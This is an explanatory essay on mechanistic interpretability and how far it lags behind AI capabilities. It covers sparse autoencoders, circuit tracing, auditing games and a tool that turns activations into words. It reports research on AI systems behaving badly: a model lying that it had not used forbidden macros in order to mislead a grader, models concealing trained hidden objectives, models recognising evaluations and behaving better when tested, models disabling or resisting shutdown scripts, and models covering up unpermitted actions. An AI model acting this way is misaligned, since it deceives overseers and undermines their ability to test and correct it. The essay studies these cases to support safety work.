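# How to speed up interpretability research relative to AI capabilities

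## What is interpretability, and why is it described as a race?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying the model's internal computation. It mostly studies large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most prominent in debates about AI safety, tries to reverse-engineer a model's computation into parts and the links between them. Its supporters hope that understanding how a model works will let people spot a dangerous tendency before it does harm. Many also fear that this ability will come too late, because AI companies are improving their models faster than anyone is learning to explain them. This fear is why interpretability is described as a race, and it has led to proposals ranging from recruiting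 more researchers to delaying the most powerful systems.

### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

A programmer decides what each line of ordinary software does, but a language model gets its behaviour from training. Engineers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, which then adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers, states that developers therefore design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems "are grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

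The opacity is of an odd kind, because the company that owns a model can look at every number in it. What it lacks is the meaning of the numbers. As a model processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of values, the activations, and passes them on. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) offers a simple case to think with, in which a network has to represent three colours in only two dimensions. Suppose that training settles on the following code (the values are invented, but a real network could learn something like them):

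| Colour in the input | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone who looks inside the model and finds the pair (−0.5, 0.87) has all the activations but doesn't know that they stand for green. Looking at one neuron at a time hardly helps, because the first neuron reacts to all three colours and the colour is represented by both values together. A large model has thousands of such values at each layer, and nobody has a table showing what their combinations represent.

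Researchers also cannot assume that a model solves a problem the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. The researchers who studied the network worked out its method only in retrospect.

### Features, circuits and probes

Researchers call a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a *feature*. In the table, the direction (−0.5, 0.87) is the feature for green. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations, which add up when several concepts are present. The paper tries three working definitions of the word without firmly adopting any of them. Researchers still haven't agreed on what the field's basic unit is.

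Early work on image models encouraged the hope that each neuron would stand for one thing. Some did, such as a "car detector" Amodei mentions, which responded to the output of wheel detectors below it. But most neurons in language models turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

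The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network packs more concepts than it has neurons into overlapping combinations of neurons. The colours show how the packing can work. To test for a colour, a later layer multiplies the activations by that colour's direction, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. For an input that contains only green, the totals are about 1 for green and −0.5 for each of the others, so green survives and the rest vanish. If red and green occur together, the activations become (0.5, 0.87) and both colours come out at half strength. If all three occur together, the activations cancel to zero and the information is gone. A network can thus get away with overlapping codes so long as few of the concepts turn up at once, a condition known as sparsity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* states the general picture as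 a chain of inequalities, in which ≪ means "far fewer than":

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible patterns of active features

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small artificial networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When the researchers made the features rare, it began to store more of them, with some interference between them. This showed that superposition can happen, but the researchers cautioned that it was unclear what would generalise from toy networks to real ones. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful.

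To separate these overlapping concepts, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which a person or another AI model labels by looking at the texts that trigger it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The rebuilt activations also lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

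A *circuit* is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a step of computation. The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model supplies "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence, or it might work out the state first. To find out, the researchers built a copy of the model in which 30 million features that are easier to read stand in for part of the original network. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls this copy a replacement model. In it, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to push the output towards "Austin". The copy also has a parallel shortcut that skips the Texas step.

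A diagram drawn from a copy proves little about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and substituted those for the Texas features in the original sentence. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to produce its answer. This example is one of the method's successes. Tracing gave its inventors satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

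A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, and it takes much less compute to train than a sparse autoencoder. A researcher could collect the activations for many sentences about Texas and many about other things, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The researcher has to choose the concept beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A probe also detects only a correlation, so a successful Texas probe would show that the activations contain information about Texas when the model reads "Dallas", but not whether the model uses that information to arrive at "Austin".

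### Amodei's case for looking inside

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes many problems with AI to the opacity of the models. The most serious is that a model might develop goals its makers never intended, including a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers who cannot see how the model works can neither predict such behaviour nor rule it out. Opacity also makes evidence of these risks hard to find. When he wrote, he knew of no solid real-world case of a model scheming for power, only theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable, and he said he sympathised with both groups. He also worries about misuse. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they discover jailbreaks, the tricks that defeat this training, only when somebody stumbles on one. A less serious problem is that opacity limits where models can be used. Banks,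 for instance, cannot use an unexplainable model for mortgage decisions where the law requires a reason.

He proposes an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of revealing many kinds of faults, such as a tendency to lie or weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would use it to diagnose a problem, treat it, and then scan the model again. This is much harder than tracing the Dallas circuit, which explains a single answer, because the scan would have to support claims about how a model tends to behave in situations nobody has tried.

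Developers already question models and watch what they do, and Amodei grants that they learn from it. But where the suspected fault is deceit, he compares the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies a reason for caution that is, if anything, stronger, because it shows that a model's self-report can be wrong even without deceit. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the sum 36 + 59. Internally, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got there, its answer was the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Nothing suggests an attempt to mislead. The model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, and there was no reason for the two to match.

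The same goes for the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number but showed no internal sign of having done so. It also describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, satisfying the biases of the scoring systems used in its training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. The second result deserves more weight, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it could have missed a calculation that did take place.

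Amodei also argues that interpretability can provide an independent check on a model. Training rewards a model for appearing well behaved, so it may produce a model that only appears that way. Examining the model's internals can serve as a separate check if the examination has played no part in training. If developers trained a model to produce clean scans, the scans would no longer be informative. Amodei therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train on interpretability results, and to limit how often they use the results to guide changes to a model under development.

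Amodei proposes three ways to speed up interpretability research. More researchers in companies, universities and non-profits can work on it directly. Governments can pass light-touch rules that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Governments can also restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which might give democracies a lead, and they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

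Amodei has a stake in the argument. His company, Anthropic, sells AI models, employs one of the leading interpretability teams and, as the essay announces, plans to use the research for commercial advantage. He had also favoured export controls for geopolitical reasons long before he tied them to interpretability. This background is relevant to the premise that the advance of AI is "inexorable" and that people can steer it but cannot stop it, though it does not refute the argument.

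### A goal measured against a moving target

On that premise, the absolute pace of interpretability research matters less than whether people can examine a given kind of system by the time they come to rely on it. Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years and feared that enormously capable systems might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he had expected such systems in 2060, the same pace of research would have given little cause for alarm.

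Suppose, for illustration, that an adequate interpretability check for a future AI system needs eight years of work at the present pace, and that the system will arrive in three. Even doubling the pace would cut the work only to four years, so the check would be a year late. Delaying the system by a year would close that gap. So would needing only three quarters of the understanding researchers had planned for, since six years of work would take three at double the pace. An intervention can therefore help by speeding up interpretability, slowing capabilities or reducing how much has to be understood. One that speeds up both interpretability and capabilities may help much less than it seems to. If doubling the pace of interpretability also brought the system forward by a year, the check would be two years late.

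Developers might settle for a reliable answer to one question, such as whether a model is lying, and leave most of its workings unexplained. Or they might build models that are easier to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues review several attempts to do this by forcing activations or weights to be sparse during training. Many of the direct attempts to make activations interpretable have so far reduced the models' performance and still allowed superposition.

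The race metaphor is misleading in one respect, because there is no single finishing line. Amodei says that each advance in interpretability makes people somewhat more likely to find a model's problems. But the task gets harder as models grow, because larger models are more complicated and training a sparse autoencoder on them takes more compute. Sharkey and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the compute needed grows faster or slower than the models do. The field can therefore make steady progress and still understand a shrinking share of the systems in use.

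The general idea is older than language models. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a philosopher's survey of threats to humanity's survival, named it *differential technological development*. Bostrom started from much the same premise as Amodei, that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant pressing ahead with vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could mount an attack. He counted developments that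 helped attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them first.

When the principle is applied to AI, interpretability counts as a protective technology and raw capability as a hazardous one. In 2002, however, Bostrom applied it differently. He thought it desirable to develop superintelligence early, because humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help with the other threats, particularly nanotechnology.

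The physicist Michael Nielsen questions that passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle, and he wonders how far such judgements depend on what people are worried about at the time. He also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, since they can be worth having even when some people evade them, just as a lock is worth having though it will not stop a determined burglar. If he is right, slowing capabilities deserves more attention than it would get if people assumed that progress could not be stopped.

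Nielsen's main complaint is that the sorting is hard. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind one may be more willing to strike first. He concludes that independent and varied judges should regularly review how any line of research is classified. The same doubt applies to interpretability, since Sharkey and colleagues list better training and more efficient operation of AI models among the field's goals, alongside monitoring and control.

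## How far is interpretability behind, and what would catching up mean?

Amodei gave the gap in years, but its size depends on what interpretability has to achieve. People who agree about the state of the research may still disagree about the gap because they have different targets in mind. Some look at how much of a model researchers can explain, or at benchmark scores. Others ask whether investigators can find a flaw planted in a model, or whether a company uses the findings when it decides whether to release a model.

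### How much of a model can researchers explain?

The most literal target is to find some share of all the concepts in a model. Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is at most 3% of the total if a model contains a billion concepts or more, as Amodei suspects. This figure deserves little weight, because the billion is a guess and the 30 million depends partly on how large a sparse autoencoder the researchers chose to train.

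It is also unclear when a feature counts as explained. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Features that had seemed clear became vague on closer inspection, so any count of explained components would have had to be revised down. For example, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

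Reconstruction is easier to define. It measures how closely a method can rebuild a model's activations from the method's description of them. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that reconstruction gave the team a number to improve, but that he came to wonder whether the work was helping. His doubt seems right, because a method could rebuild 95% of a model's activations and still lose the part that would have shown the model was lying.

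### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei announced Anthropic's goal of making interpretability useful enough to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Checking "most" requires a list of the problems, and checking "reliably" requires knowing how often the methods miss a problem or raise a false alarm. "By 2027" could also mean the start or the end of that year. Anthropic does not appear to have published a progress report on this goal, so outsiders have to judge it from narrower commitments.

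The closest of these dates from February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company undertook to examine its new models' tendencies in "alignment assessments", and to use interpretability in a way that added meaningful information beyond what behavioural tests provide. It set a deadline of 1 October. The company was highly confident about the rest of the goal but only moderately confident about the interpretability part, and it warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time before release.

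On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal in that form. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Interpretability is therefore in regular use, but this doesn't show that its methods are reliable, because a system card can include a finding without anyone knowing how many similar problems the same methods missed.

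Anthropic does not seem to rely on these methods alone. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It bases this on experience with earlier models and knowledge of its training processes, as well as on the alignment assessment. Among other limitations, it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

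Other companies have begun to use interpretability in their checks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI signed an agreement in November 2026 for researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to work inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

### The race as arithmetic

Amodei's two forecasts, five to ten years for a reliable scan and very powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027, make it possible to put a rough number on the speed-up the field needs. Suppose that the field had two years, from April 2025 to April 2027. Then

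required pace = years of work at the expected pace ÷ years available

which gives 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times the expected pace if the work is short, and 10 ÷ 2 = 5 times if it is long.

Most of those two years have now passed. If the field has kept to the expected pace, it had done 20 months' worth of the work by December 2026 and had 40 to 100 months' worth left. The table shows the pace it needs for several arrival dates, depending on when the acceleration starts.

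| Very powerful AI arrives in | Pace needed if the speed-up began in April 2025 | Pace needed if it begins in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 2.5 to 5 times | 10 to 25 times |
| December 2027 | 1.9 to 3.8 times | 3.3 to 8.3 times |
| December 2028 | 1.4 to 2.7 times | 1.7 to 4.2 times |
| December 2029 | 1.1 to 2.1 times | 1.1 to 2.8 times |

The calculation assumes a fixed amount of work done at a steady rate, and both assumptions may be wrong. Amodei's estimate of five to ten years was a personal judgement about where the field's "current trajectory" would lead. If that trajectory already included growth in staff and funding, that growth doesn't count towards the speed-up. The amount of work may also grow as models become more complicated. If scanning the models of 2027 takes 50% more work than he had in mind, the speed-up needed to finish in two years rises from 2.5–5 times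 to 3.75–7.5 times.

Progress may equally come in jumps. Amodei points out that a year before his essay, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. Another jump of that size could make the whole table too pessimistic.

The arrival date makes the largest difference, and the news of late 2026 mostly suggests it will be sooner. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193* (2026), quotes a warning from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Soon afterwards METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported on how fast AI research is accelerating. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #194* (2026), many people then made large changes to their forecasts, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence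 explosion in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

Mowshowitz thinks that many of them overreacted. He takes the danger in 2027 seriously but tells readers to be prepared to reach 2029 with things looking mostly normal. If the field starts to accelerate now, it would need to move at 3.3 to 8.3 times its expected pace in the 2027 case, and 1.1 to 2.8 times in the 2029 case. The 2029 pace is a demanding but ordinary thing to ask of a research field, but the 2027 pace may be impossible unless AI also speeds up interpretability.

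Small delays barely change the required pace. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic has moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If that delayed very powerful AI by six weeks, from December 2027 to early 2028, the required pace would fall only to between 3.0 and 7.5 times.

### Can auditors find a flaw that somebody has planted?

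The arithmetic doesn't measure where the field stands now. The most informative evidence on that comes from auditing games, blind tests in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. The organisers know the right answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model.

In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of researchers who did not know what the objective was. This was the version of Claude, mentioned earlier, that tried to satisfy the biases of the scoring systems used in its training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that such scoring systems supposedly share. Some were harmless,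 such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. To succeed, an auditor had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as the chocolate.

Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. It is hard to say how much the tools helped, because the researchers could also analyse training data.

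In a later experiment, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise, researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it a sparse autoencoder. The agent could win if they had trained the autoencoder on the same data as the flawed model, but it failed if the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a search engine for incriminating text. That would be much less useful in practice, since a dangerous tendency might develop without any document that describes it.

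Anthropic has also tested its whole pre-release audit in this way. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues applied it to three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is a good result, but the sample is small. An audit with a 50% chance of catching each saboteur would catch all three one time in eight. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and people want interpretability mainly to detect sabotage that models hide. The researchers conclude only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

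### A tool that puts activations into words

In May 2026 Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that did better at the harder game. To build one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the model's activations at a single point in a text and writes a few short passages about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and tries to rebuild the activations as a list of numbers. Training rewards the pair when the numbers are close to the original activations.

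The three-colour code from the previous section shows why this might work. Suppose that the original activations are (−0.5, 0.87), the code for green. If the verbaliser writes "a colour", the reconstructor can do no better than return the average of the three codes, which is (0, 0). If the verbaliser writes "not red", the best guess is the midpoint between green and blue, (−0.5, 0). If it writes "green", the reconstructor can return the right numbers. The researchers score the results by the fraction of variance explained:

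score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

In the green example, the three descriptions score about 0, 0.25 and 1. A more informative description scores higher, although nobody has given the verbaliser an explanation of what the activations mean.

But the score doesn't require the words to have their usual meaning. The two copies could use "banana" to mean green and score just as well. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of texts. This typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main stage of training raised it to 0.6–0.8. Some early runs without the summaries ended up producing garbled text even as their scores rose. The researchers also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their parts and translating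 them into French. The score dropped only a little each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False details are harder to fix. A reconstructor can learn to ignore them, so they need not reduce the pair's performance much. In one case, the tool's explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. The researchers found that the tool was right more often about general themes than about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. They treat the explanations as leads to check by other means.

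One of these leads exposed a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the tool's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

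A benchmark can miss this sort of usefulness. The same researchers measured their tool on five tasks with known answers, and its scores rose during training, in one case only from 83% to 86%. But they note that an ordinary language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. The tasks therefore help to compare versions of the tool, but they do not show that it reveals anything a reader of the text could not have worked out.

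The auditing game is a better test of that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI auditor investigate the same flawed model from 2025. They trained the tool only on general text, without the invented documents, and in the most demanding version they also denied the auditor access to the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

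So the tool raised the success rate at least fourfold, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But the auditor would usually also produce eight or nine wrong reports, and in a real audit nobody would have an answer key to identify the right one.

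Several details of the experiment affect how well the result applies to real audits. The tool revealed the motive when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when they used a later layer. It helped the auditor connect a quirk to the motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the auditor found. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of the flawed model's training, it did well by searching alone, and the tool added nothing. An AI model judged which reports had won, using a rubric that the researchers had revised because an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously. The results are a clear advance on earlier tools but still a long way from reliable detection of most problems.

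### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

While these tools improve, developers have begun to learn less from reading a model's chain of thought, which is the easiest way to monitor it without them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December post on the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader is less likely to catch a problem in it.

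The result on Mythos 5.2 mainly shows that the model has less need to write out its reasoning, though it might still do so faithfully. The OpenAI finding is about what a reader can detect. Together they suggest that reading a model's written reasoning, which developers now rely on as a check, will become less effective as models become more capable, and that interpretability will have to make up some of the difference.

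Models have already left important information out of their written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. Nothing in its written output explained why, but the natural language autoencoder produced explanations about misleading the grader.

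The researchers studied a simpler version of this behaviour with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but told it in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives, that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's explanations, converted the edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, so the tool had picked up something that influenced the answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not seem to reproduce it through the public version of the model.

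Unwritten reasoning also undermines the safety tests that developers use to decide whether to release a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool's explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognised the test, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

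Nobody can check these percentages directly, because no one knows what the model has recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether they change in the expected direction. The percentages rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards those it has when told it is being tested, and tended to fall when the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, but it does not make 26% a trustworthy estimate. In one test, the tool detected recognition less often than the model openly wrote about it.

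The compute this tool requires limits how much of the growing need it can meet. It generates about 500 tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads. The researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and infeasible to do so throughout a large training run. Training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips. Probes and sparse autoencoders take less compute to run and might handle that volume.

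Meanwhile, interpretability researchers have more and more to do. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents often want to know what the model was representing internally when it acted. His team used to focus on a long-term programme to understand neural networks completely. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor activations during training and use.

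## Which kind of interpretability research is worth speeding up?

Extra money and staff help only if the research they support can succeed. If a programme has a one-in-five chance of ever producing a reliable scan, doubling its pace has only a one-in-five chance of bringing that scan forward. Researchers disagree about which programmes deserve the effort. Since December 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. But in October 2026, a researcher whose earlier work had helped make the field pessimistic argued that explaining whole networks may be much easier than most people thought.

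### The ambitious programme and its main tool

Ambitious interpretability aims to understand most or all of a network's mechanisms. Anthropic's former plan, as Lindsey describes it, was to decompose a model into interpretable components and then work out how they interact to produce behaviour. Success would be very valuable because an auditor with a complete account of a model would not have to guess which problems to look for, such as flattery or sabotage. The auditor could also confirm that a dangerous mechanism was absent, which no number of passed tests can show.

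The decomposition has to come first, and superposition made it difficult. Olah recalls in *The Next Five Hurdles* (2024) that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. Sparse autoencoders seemed to be the solution, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted them, hoping to find a readable form for any activation.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoder features often did poorly on downstream tasks, meaning practical jobs beyond rebuilding the activations. One was classification. A probe trained on raw activations may rely on accidents in its training examples, such as all the lies being short. The team predicted that if autoencoder features are real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them would avoid this problem and work better on unfamiliar text, but found that this was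 mostly untrue. The features also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. In one partial exception the team mentions, other researchers got better detectors of personal information from autoencoder features, though not on text that was all in English.

Researchers have still used autoencoders to find things that nobody was looking for, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about the person or thing under discussion. Nanda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset of examples. They cut back their own work on autoencoders because the results didn't seem to justify the field's level of investment. But in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still described autoencoders as a valuable tool and were developing a new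 version.

For the ambitious programme, the greater difficulty is what autoencoders leave out. When researchers make one larger, it picks up concepts that had been lost in the smaller one's reconstruction error. The error therefore contains real content, and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that it is going away. A list of features also omits how the features are arranged. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, gives the days of the week as an example. Some networks place the seven days in a plane, much like points on a circle, so that day number *k* has the coordinates

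(cos(360° × *k* ÷ 7), sin(360° × *k* ÷ 7))

and a turn of about 51 degrees converts any day into the next. Someone who had only a list of seven features, one per day, would miss this. Sharkey's team is trying another ambitious route, which splits up the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

Researchers had judged autoencoders partly by how well their features could be explained in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed that this score can mislead. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so one would expect to find little in it worth explaining.

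A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature. It then predicted, from the explanation alone, whether the words marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. In the larger Pythia models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Both did far better than a control in which the researchers fed the network fresh noise in place of each word.

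Heap and colleagues suspect that language already contains sparse patterns, which even a random network preserves or amplifies. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to explain, but it reveals nothing about what the network has learned. To separate such features from more abstract ones, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. They used the entropy

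H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight words connected with deceit has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In random networks the features stayed simple.

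Autoencoders therefore do find something in trained networks that random networks lack, but a team that looked only at its average explanation score could have missed the difference. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their measurements on a random network.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By December 2025 Nanda and colleagues had given up complete reverse-engineering as their goal, partly because they were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Besides superposition and the autoencoders' errors, they cite self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one, so that the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does. Current models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, which is much harder to trace than a single answer.

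They also saw new opportunities, because models had begun to do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested, and researchers had learned to plant flaws in models to study them.

The team now practises *pragmatic interpretability*, which aims to solve particular safety problems with whichever method works best, whether or not it looks inside the model. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly make advanced AI safer, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the future one. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

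Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team responded with a technique called *steering*. In its simplest form, researchers record the activations for two contrasting prompts, one that suggests a test and one that does not, and treat the difference as the direction for "this is a test". They then subtract that direction while the model works:

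new activations = original activations − strength × (activations for the test prompt − activations for the ordinary prompt)

When the model's awareness of being tested was partly suppressed, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Getting this result did not require a detailed understanding of how the model recognised a test. Nanda and colleagues were also surprised that a single pair of prompts gave the best result, since they would have expected sparse autoencoders to supply a cleaner direction. They caution that the subtracted direction might include something related to misalignment, in which case the intervention would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover. They doubt that this happened, but the possibility shows why a proxy task needs its own checks.

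Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. For example, they studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through some maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority, although the behaviour could look like self-preservation. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. (Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with such an instruction.) Funding for pragmatic interpretability may therefore pay for work that many people wouldn't call interpretability, as Nanda and colleagues readily accept.

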